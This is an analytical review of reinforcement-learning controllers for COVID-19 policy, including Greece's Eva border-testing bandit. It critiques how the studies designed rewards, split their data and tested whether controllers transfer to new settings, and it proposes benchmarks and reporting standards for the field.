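The trained controller mostly recommended earlier and stricter measures than governments took. It advised at least a minimal restriction on or before the day of a country's first case. That advice may reflect the design of the reward more than the epidemics. When growth in cases does not change, the controller receives a positive reward only if at least one measure is in force or the country already has a case. Before the first case there is no growth to change, so the controller receives a reward only if it imposes a restriction. It would therefore learn to act early even if early action had no effect.

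Kwak and colleagues checked the controller's advice by comparing how far government measures differed from it with how the outbreak developed. Outbreaks accelerated when governments were less strict than the controller advised. But a rule that called for a lockdown whenever cases accelerated would produce the same pattern even if lockdowns had no effect. They also ran scenarios in a compartmental model, and the results suggested that the controller's advice could reduce the burden of disease. This was a form of replay, with the weaknesses described above.

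One of their comparisons bears on transfer over time. They trained the controller separately on the first three months of data, the last three months and the whole period. The version trained on the first three months recommended strict measures at first, relaxed them from mid-March 2020 and reached the minimum level by the end of the month. Until April, the version trained on the whole period recommended stricter measures than governments were taking. The same algorithm gave nearly opposite advice for late March depending on which months it was trained on, and which advice was better can't be determined from the record.

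In *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) used the same measures and a similar network with data from 186 countries. They used 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They tested the controller by running two simulations from the same real starting conditions, one with the governments' decisions and one with the controller's. After 100 steps, the controller had a cumulative reward of about 12.5%, compared with 9.5% for governments.

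This tests transfer to new countries only if Abdollahi and colleagues kept each country's data within one set. They write that the three sets had "balanced pandemic conditions" but don't say whether they divided the data by country. The 2,926 test samples could be 77 observations from each of 38 countries, about a fifth of the 186, or a random fifth of all observations. If the split was random, the controller could have trained on a country's tenth and twelfth weeks and been tested on its eleventh. Its seven inputs include population size, which nearly identifies the country, so the network could partly memorise how each country's outbreak went. The same doubt applies to Kwak and colleagues, who divided their data 7:2:1 and included latitude and longitude among the inputs.

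The score itself is hard to interpret. Abdollahi and colleagues define the reward for each step as −2ΔI − ΔD + ΔR, where the terms are the changes in infections, deaths and recoveries. Added up over a whole run, the changes in between cancel out:

total = −2(I_end − I_start) − (D_end − D_start) + (R_end − R_start)

If I is the share of people currently infected, it is close to zero before and after an outbreak, so the total is roughly recoveries minus deaths. An outbreak that infects 20% of the population and kills 0.2% would score 19.6%, while one that infects 1% and kills nobody would score only 1%. The symbol I can't stand for cumulative cases, because the total would then never be positive. On this reading, the controller's higher score could mean that more people caught the disease. Abdollahi and colleagues conclude that the controller reduced infections and deaths, but for the historical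 test they report only the combined score.

The controller also varied its choices very little. It combined a moderate lockdown with a moderate travel restriction in 57% of decisions, and used the travel restriction alone in another 41%. Governments chose that combination in only about 7% of cases. Even if a government that adopted it had a 90% chance of keeping it each week, only about 3% of ten-week periods would use it throughout. Importance weighting would have very few matching periods to use, so the result depends on the model used for the replay, which Abdollahi and colleagues do not describe.

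They interpret the moderate choices as a learned preference for balance. But the reward includes no cost for restrictions, so the controller had no trade-off to make. If strict lockdowns reduced infections in the model, and fewer infections raised the reward, the controller should have used them. It never did, possibly because governments locked down when outbreaks were at their worst, so lockdowns coincided with bad outcomes in the data. Comparing the controller with a fixed rule that always applies the two moderate measures would show whether it had learned to respond to outbreaks at all.

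Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the controller, because it learned from the full history of the pandemic, which governments did not have when they acted. They are also uncertain whether the findings extend to other pathogens.

In their second study, they trained a new controller in a simulated SEIRD epidemic (the SEIR model with deaths added) and compared its early performance with its later performance, so the study does not test the first controller. They had removed six country characteristics from the inputs so that the record and the simulator would match. The controller trained on the record could therefore have run unchanged in the simulator, which would have tested a frozen controller.

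### How Eva chose whom to test

From 6 August to 30 October 2020, Greece used a learning controller called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* describes the system, which Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues designed with the Greek government. In August and September, about 41,800 households were due to arrive each day, and Greece had 5,400 tests a day, enough for about 17% of actual arrivals.

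Before travelling, every household filled in a form giving its origin, age groups and genders. According to *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, each traveller then received a code that indicated to border staff whether to test them, and those tested were advised to isolate until their result came.

Eva is a multi-armed bandit, a type of reinforcement learning for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The options are types of traveller, and the reward is an infection found. Each test gives information only about the type of traveller tested. If Eva always tested the types with the highest known infection rates, it would soon have no recent data on the others and would miss a sudden rise among them. It therefore has to use some tests to learn about those other types.

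The designers grouped travellers mainly by country, because combining every age group, gender and region would have produced more than 500,000 types. They used LASSO, a regression method that discards weak predictors, to find regions whose results differed from the rest of the country's. If Madrid's results differed, Spain became two types, "Madrid" and "not Madrid". Over the summer, the method separated only a handful of regions and never an age group or gender.

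Even by country, the raw data were too sparse to use directly. Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, and the typical error in a country's raw rate was about nine times that. Bastani and colleagues therefore combined each type's results with the average across all types:

estimate = [S₀/(S₀ + n)] × average rate + [n/(S₀ + n)] × observed rate

Here n is the number of tests on that type in the past two weeks, and S₀ is the weight of the average. This approach is called empirical Bayes because the data determine both the average and S₀. Suppose the average is 0.2% and S₀ is 200. A country with one positive among 50 tests has an observed rate of 2% but an estimate of 0.56%. A country with 100 positives among 5,000 tests has the same observed rate but an estimate of 1.93%.

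Eva ranked the types by a Gittins index, which combines a type's estimated infection rate with the value of learning more about it. A type's index is roughly the infection rate at which another type, whose rate was known exactly, would be equally worth testing. Bastani and colleagues counted the benefit of learning for only one day ahead, because infection rates changed too quickly for older data to stay useful.

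Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, and Eva had to plan each day's tests in the morning. A standard bandit would keep testing an uncertain type until the first results arrived, which could waste thousands of tests. Eva instead updated its uncertainty as soon as it assigned a test. It describes a type's infection rate by a beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean r = α/(α + β). For every pending test, it adds the expected result:

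α ← α + r

β ← β + (1 − r)

The mean stays the same, but the distribution narrows. For the country with one positive in 50 tests, α + β is 250 and the standard deviation is 0.47 percentage points. After Eva assigns another 250 tests, it falls to 0.33 points, so the country ranks lower and the remaining tests go elsewhere. When the actual results arrive, they replace the expected ones.

Bastani and colleagues computed the plan for 1 September with and without this step. Without it, the algorithm tested more than half the arrivals of a type with an infection rate of 0.54 per 1,000, but only about 30% of those of a type with a rate of 2.89 per 1,000. With it, the algorithm tested nearly everyone of the riskier type and very few of the safer one.

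They also tried estimating infection rates with gradient boosting, a more complex method. Adding one positive traveller from one country to two weeks of data changed the method's estimates for other countries by between −81% and +504%. Officials used Eva's estimates when deciding on travel rules for whole countries, so these swings could have had diplomatic consequences.

### What Eva's gains measure

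The table shows how many asymptomatic infected travellers Eva found for each one that another rule would have found with the same number of tests.

| Alternative | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Testing in proportion to the origin country's public figures | 1.25 to 1.45 | 1.09 to 1.14 |

(The public figures were cases per person, deaths per person or the share of tests that were positive, each used in a separate rule.)

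These comparisons are also counterfactual, but the record supports them much better than it supports a comparison of lockdowns, because a border test does not change how many people on that day's flights are infected and Eva tested some travellers of every type. Suppose Eva tested 8,000 of 10,000 arrivals of a risky type and found 80 infections, and tested 2,000 of 50,000 arrivals of a safer type and found 4. Each infection found represents 1.25 infected arrivals in the risky type and 25 in the safer one, so each type had an estimated 100 infected arrivals. Testing 10,000 of the 60,000 arrivals at random would find about 33 infections, compared with Eva's 84. These weights stay moderate because each traveller involves only one decision. The tests used for learning also make the evaluation possible, although the estimate for the safer type depends on just four infected people.

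Bastani and colleagues attribute the advantage over the public-figure rules solely to learning from recent test results. Such learning would help partly because public data typically reflect a rise in cases about nine days late, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece*. But the rules also allocate tests differently. Suppose 1,000 travellers arrive from each of two countries, with infection rates of 1% and 0.2%, and there are 600 tests. Testing in proportion to risk assigns 500 tests to the first country and 100 to the second, and finds 5.2 infections on average. Giving all 600 to the first finds 6, about 15% more, using the same information. A fairer comparison would use a rule that ranks countries by their public figures and tests the riskiest arrivals first.

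Most infected travellers still entered undetected. Testing 17% of arrivals at random would find about 17% of infections, so a detection rate 1.85 times as high implies that Eva found about 31%. Exemplars in Global Health puts the share Eva found at about 40%.

The gains also don't measure how much Eva slowed the epidemic inside Greece, which returned to lockdown at the end of October. *Molecular Epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 in Greece* reports low onward transmission after the summer reopening, but it excluded samples from travellers tested at the border and can't isolate Eva's contribution.

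Eva is still the strongest field evidence on learned epidemic controllers. For almost three months, it made decisions about real people despite delays and shortages, while infection rates changed in some 170 countries of origin. Its designers compared it with rules that governments could have used instead, and it beat every rule in both periods.

Eva's use at Greece's borders is weak evidence about transfer, however, because Eva was refitted to its own test results from the previous two weeks. It never had to apply a rule learned in one epidemic to another. The closest it came was using the average of all traveler types as an estimate for a country with few tests, which it corrected as results arrived.

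Eva's task was also easier than choosing measures for a city. A wrong choice wasted some tests and let some infected people through, but it did not alter the infection rates Eva was estimating. A controller that closes schools changes the epidemic it is observing, and the effect may take weeks to appear. Closing a small sample of a city's schools would not show what closing all of them would do. Eva's success shows that rapid learning from local data can work in practice, but not whether a controller trained on one city's outbreak would choose good restrictions in another.

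### Later deployments

Greece kept using Eva after 2020. In June 2021, Greek City Times' *Greece is open for tourists* (2021) published entry rules that named Eva as the system for selecting travellers. By August, according to GTP's *Greece* (2021), Eva was used to choose people for rapid tests, while a fixed rule required unvaccinated travellers from 16 countries to take a test on arrival. In March 2022, Lefkada Slow Guide (2022) still described selection by a "health algorithm" in use since the summer of 2020.

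These later seasons would have been a harder test of Eva than the first. Most travellers had to show proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test, so a country's public case figures were a less reliable guide to infection among people arriving from it. Rapid tests, which Greece had not approved in 2020, also made it cheaper to test more people. Exemplars in Global Health notes that Eva offers little benefit to a country that can test everyone. The entry rules show that Eva remained in use but not how many infections it found.

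Another bandit algorithm chose community testing sites in Columbus, Ohio, from August to October 2021. *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding* examined whether staff could move between sites at short notice and whether residents would still come if they learned the locations only a few days ahead. The study counted it as one sign of success if the share of positive tests exceeded the estimated infection rate in the surrounding community. This standard is easy to meet, because people who feel ill are more likely to seek a test wherever the site is. The study presents its results as evidence about operations and states that a formal test of effectiveness would require a large cluster-randomised trial, in which areas are randomly assigned to use the algorithm or not.

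## What reviews of the field report about generalisation

Bolshov and Chumachenko published the most detailed review of learned epidemic control in June 2026. It covers only deep reinforcement learning, the kind that uses neural networks, and only controllers that choose measures such as lockdowns and school closures. It excludes programs that allocate tests or trace contacts, so it does not cover Eva. As a scoping review, it maps what researchers have done without grading how well they did it.

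On 23 December 2025, the reviewers searched four databases (IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, ScienceDirect and Scopus) for studies published in English since 2014. A record had to contain terms for reinforcement learning, for epidemics, and for agent-based or multi-agent modelling. The search returned 512 records. After removing 17 duplicates and 460 irrelevant papers, the reviewers read the remaining 35 in full. They rejected 25 of these, 17 because no controller chose epidemic measures, six because they used no reinforcement learning, and two because they used no deep learning. They found three more studies in reference lists, for a total of 13.

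Their conclusions seem mixed. They write that controllers kept performing well as conditions changed and populations grew in studies that tested adaptability, which they take as a sign of "strong generalization and robustness". But they also find that few studies measure uncertainty or check how a controller performs on changed data, and they warn that controllers trained on idealised models may fail when real people behave unpredictably.

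### How both conclusions can hold

Three different tests can count as evidence of adaptability, and only one of them moves a frozen controller.

In a sensitivity analysis of the simulator, researchers change a parameter and record the effect on the simulated epidemic, which doesn't require a learned controller. Kompella and colleagues, for example, scaled the infection rate and the contact rates up and down, recorded the effect on peaks and deaths, and used the results to calibrate their simulator. Eleven of the 13 studies include some sensitivity analysis, but for at least six of those 11, Bolshov and Chumachenko describe only effects on the epidemic or on the model's fit to data.

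Retraining in a second place is another such test. In *Reinforcement learning based framework for COVID-19 resource allocation*, Zong and Luo (2022) simulated California, Arizona, Nevada and Utah and trained a separate controller for each state. California's controller used long lockdowns, while Utah's used hardly any. Bolshov and Chumachenko describe this as adapting to each state's conditions, but the controllers adapted during training. The simulated states were also less distinct than the real ones, because the simulator combined American demographic data with a disease model tuned to Swedish deaths.

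Only a frozen test, which runs a controller in a new setting without retraining it, shows how the controller performs there. Measuring transfer loss also requires the score of a controller retrained in that setting, for comparison. A sensitivity analysis of the simulator provides neither score.

Some of the review's confidence also comes from how it summarises the research. It states that the controller developed by Kompella and colleagues "generalizes well". Kompella and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the controller's success in a larger town "hints at the possibility" of training quickly in a small population before moving to a big city. They also considered it essential to calibrate the simulator to a community's own history before using it for real decisions there.

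Bolshov and Chumachenko cite nine studies as evidence of good performance under varying conditions. For one of these, Hu and colleagues' study of Italy's 20 regions, the review's own table lists the sensitivity analysis as "not reported". In another, by Zhang and colleagues, the analysis varied the measures rather than the disease. The review's statement about larger populations cites three studies but omits contrary evidence from Samadi and colleagues, whose controllers reduced the average probability of infection by a third in a random network of 50 nodes but by only 5% in one of 100.

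Bolshov and Chumachenko also write that all 13 studies show learned controllers beating hand-written rules and governments' strategies. But Zong and Luo say they compared theirs with two other learning algorithms, and Samadi and colleagues say they compared theirs with untrained controllers. Shuvo and colleagues, who simulated lockdowns with Canadian data, reported rewards but not infections or deaths. Bolshov and Chumachenko acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about how robust the models are without a formal appraisal of the studies, a caveat that also applies to their favourable verdict.

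### The 13 studies by type of test

Ohi, Mridha and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to restrict movement among 10,000 people wandering on a grid. Their paper, *Exploring optimal control of epidemic spread using reinforcement learning*, is another of the 13.

The entries below follow Bolshov and Chumachenko's descriptions, with details from the original papers for Libin, Kompella, Wan and Ohi. "Not stated" means the answer is unclear from these accounts.

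| Study | Places used | Disease parameters varied | Frozen controller tested outside its training setting | Compared with one trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuvo and colleagues | Four Canadian provinces | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Data from Poland, China and the United States | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Libin and colleagues | Districts of Great Britain | R0 of 1.8 and 2.4 | Yes, from isolated to connected districts | Partly, with a joint controller |
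| Zong and Luo | Four US states | Infection rate, in a check of the simulator | Not stated | Not stated |
| Guo and colleagues | King County and Beijing | Alpha and Delta variants; random R0 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hu and colleagues | Italy, as 20 linked regions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Du and colleagues (HRL4EC) | Changchun and Shanghai | R0 of 7.5 to 8.5 | Not stated | Not stated |
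| Kompella and colleagues | Invented town | Infection rate, in a check of the simulator | Yes, in a larger town | No |
| Wan and colleagues | Six Chinese cities | COVID-19 and H1N1 influenza | No, refitted | No |
| Ohi and colleagues | Invented grid at three densities | None directly | Not stated | No |
| Luo and colleagues (Hi-RICE) | Shenzhen | R0 of 2.0 to 6.5 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Samadi and colleagues | Random networks of three sizes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
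| Luo, Deng and colleagues (2025) (H2-MARL) | Four Chinese cities | Initial infection rate | Not stated; retrained for each city | Not stated |

Eight of the 13 studies used data from more than one real place, two used data from a single place, and three used invented populations. Six varied the disease while a controller was in use, and two more varied it only when checking the simulator. Two tested a frozen controller outside its training setting, one tested a refitted controller instead, and the table lists the other ten as "not stated". In the last column, one study made a partial comparison, three made none, and the other nine are listed as "not stated".

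Neither of the two frozen tests involved a new pathogen or a different real city. Kompella and colleagues changed only the size of the town, and Libin and colleagues' comparison with a joint controller does not separate transfer loss from the benefit of coordination. The table therefore contains no clean measurement of transfer loss.

Ohi and colleagues come closest to a third frozen test. They varied only the population density, running their controller at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 people per grid cell, but do not clearly state which densities it was trained on. They report that the disease does not spread properly at 0.01, so success there would prove little. At 0.03 the controller mostly imposed full lockdowns, whereas at 0.02 it used short cycles of opening and closing. This response is sensible but easy to learn, because the controller receives the current reproduction number every day. A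 health ministry would have to estimate that number from late and incomplete reports.

Some of the studies' authors are more cautious than the review. When Guo and colleagues introduced *PaCAR*, they wrote that most existing methods can't be used in real cases, partly because they don't adapt to new scenarios. Luo and colleagues list adapting to cities of different sizes as one of the remaining challenges for controllers that restrict travel.

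### A second survey with different studies

For their March 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues searched the biomedical database PubMed for publications from 2020 to 8 July 2025. They found 49 and kept 19, after dropping surveys, papers about developing simulators, off-topic papers and two they could not obtain.

One review sorts 19 studies by the problem a health authority faces. Five are about allocating scarce resources such as vaccines, ventilators and tests. Six are about balancing health against economic harm, usually by subtracting an economic cost from a health benefit. Seven are about choosing combinations of measures, and only one is about coordinating measures between regions.

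In that last study, a controller learns a lockdown strategy for jurisdiction A. "Cooperation" means that jurisdiction B adopts the same measures, and Khatami and Gopalappa assume that both outbreaks start at the same time. B is in effect using a transferred plan, but the assumption removes the difference in timing that could make the plan fail. Liu and colleagues object that training only one controller may oversimplify the problem, because each region's measures affect the other's epidemic.

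Generalisation is not one of their four problem types or their three directions for future research. They open by saying that reinforcement learning can adapt to many kinds of system, but conclude that existing work addresses "fixed problems under a specific epidemic context". They describe Eva's deployment in Greece and name incompatible data systems, conflicting interests and privacy as obstacles to coordination between regions. They do not examine whether a controller trained in one place has worked in another.

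The two reviews share only two studies, one by Ohi and colleagues and the other by Du and colleagues on HRL4EC. Differences in scope explain only part of this small overlap, because 12 of the 19 studies in Liu and colleagues' survey involve lockdowns, travel limits, quarantine or similar measures, and ten of those 12 are missing from Bolshov and Chumachenko's list. The missing studies include Kwak and colleagues' work on national records and Song and colleagues' 2022 study of travel in Beijing.

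### What the counts cannot show

The table's totals cover only 13 papers, and a different search would have produced different totals. Bolshov and Chumachenko note that their search terms favoured agent-based models, so they probably missed studies that used compartmental models and never mentioned agents. Mai and colleagues' 2023 bibliography lists at least five relevant papers that neither review includes, among them *EpidemiOptim*. Excluding studies of testing and contact tracing also leaves out Meirom and colleagues' experiments, in which a frozen controller did well on several unfamiliar contact networks. The table therefore shows how rare frozen tests are among these 13 papers, but it can't be used to estimate how often such tests succeed across the field.

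It is also unclear how Bolshov and Chumachenko treated conference papers, which account for much of the published work in machine learning. They state that they considered only journal articles, but five of their 13 studies (those led by Shuvo, Libin, Kompella, Wan and Samadi) appear in their reference list as conference or workshop papers. They count a workshop paper by Kompella's group rather than the group's journal article on the subject, *Agent-Based Markov Modeling for Improved COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Capobianco, Kompella and colleagues). Readers can't tell how many other conference papers they rejected under the journal-only rule.

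Publication bias, the tendency for successful results to be published more often than failures, could further distort the evidence. Suppose 40 groups test a frozen controller in a new city and half succeed. If 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures are published, readers will find 18 successes and four failures, an apparent success rate of 82%. Nobody knows the real proportions for epidemic controllers. Medical reviewers often look for this bias by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, but that requires a common measure of effect, which studies of epidemic controllers lack.

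Selection can also happen within a study, as when Song and colleagues reported the best of several training runs.

### A shared benchmark

Both reviews call for common benchmarks, and two of the reward functions show why. Suppose 2% of a population is infected and hospitals still have free beds. Kompella and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.1 for a day of the strictest restrictions and nothing for a day without any. Ohi and colleagues use

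reward = E × e^(−8A) − 5D

where E is economic activity as a share of its maximum, A is the percentage of people currently infected and D is the share who have died. With A = 2, the economic term is multiplied by e^(−16), or about one ten-millionth, so the day's reward is practically the same whether the economy is open or shut. A controller trained on one reward could score badly on the other in the same city with the same disease, and the low score would reveal nothing about transfer.

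Research on faulty rewards has already benefited from a shared simulator. Pan and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues and several later groups all used the simulated community that Kompella and colleagues built, which made it easier for each group to test its remedy against earlier ones. A benchmark for transfer would need one set of simulated cities and diseases for training and another for testing, with differences in reporting, compliance and the share of transmission from people without symptoms, as well as in R0. The organisers would have to keep some test settings secret so that designers could not tune their controllers to them. If they also published every submitted score, failures would be as visible as successes.

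Even a good benchmark would measure transfer only between simulators. If all its simulated cities shared a mistaken assumption, such as perfect compliance, a controller could pass every test and still fail in a real city.

### What a reporting standard would require

Researchers could adopt a reporting standard without waiting for a benchmark. For each test, they would state whether the controller was frozen, refitted or retrained, and which data from the target they used, including any used to tune the algorithm's settings or choose among training runs. One such sentence in each paper would have replaced most of the "not stated" entries in the table.

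They would also give each parameter's training range and its value in the test, so that readers could tell interpolation from extrapolation.

Researchers would report four scores in each target setting, one each for the transferred controller, a controller trained there, a threshold rule tuned there, and no action. They would report infections, deaths and days under each measure alongside the rewards, because those figures keep their meaning when the reward function changes. They would include all training runs and the worst target as well as the average, since a controller can score well on average and still fail in one city. They would also publish the trained networks so that other groups could test them in places the designers had not considered.

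Testing controllers in settings they were not trained on can take little extra computing. Libin and colleagues trained controllers for 60 combinations of district, R0 and closure budget, with five training runs per combination and 10,000 simulated epidemics per run, or 3 million epidemics in all. Each controller could also be tested, under the same closure budget, in the 19 other combinations of district and R0, which makes 1,140 new pairings. Testing the controllers from all five training runs 200 times each in every pairing would take 1.14 million epidemics, a little over a third of the number used for training.
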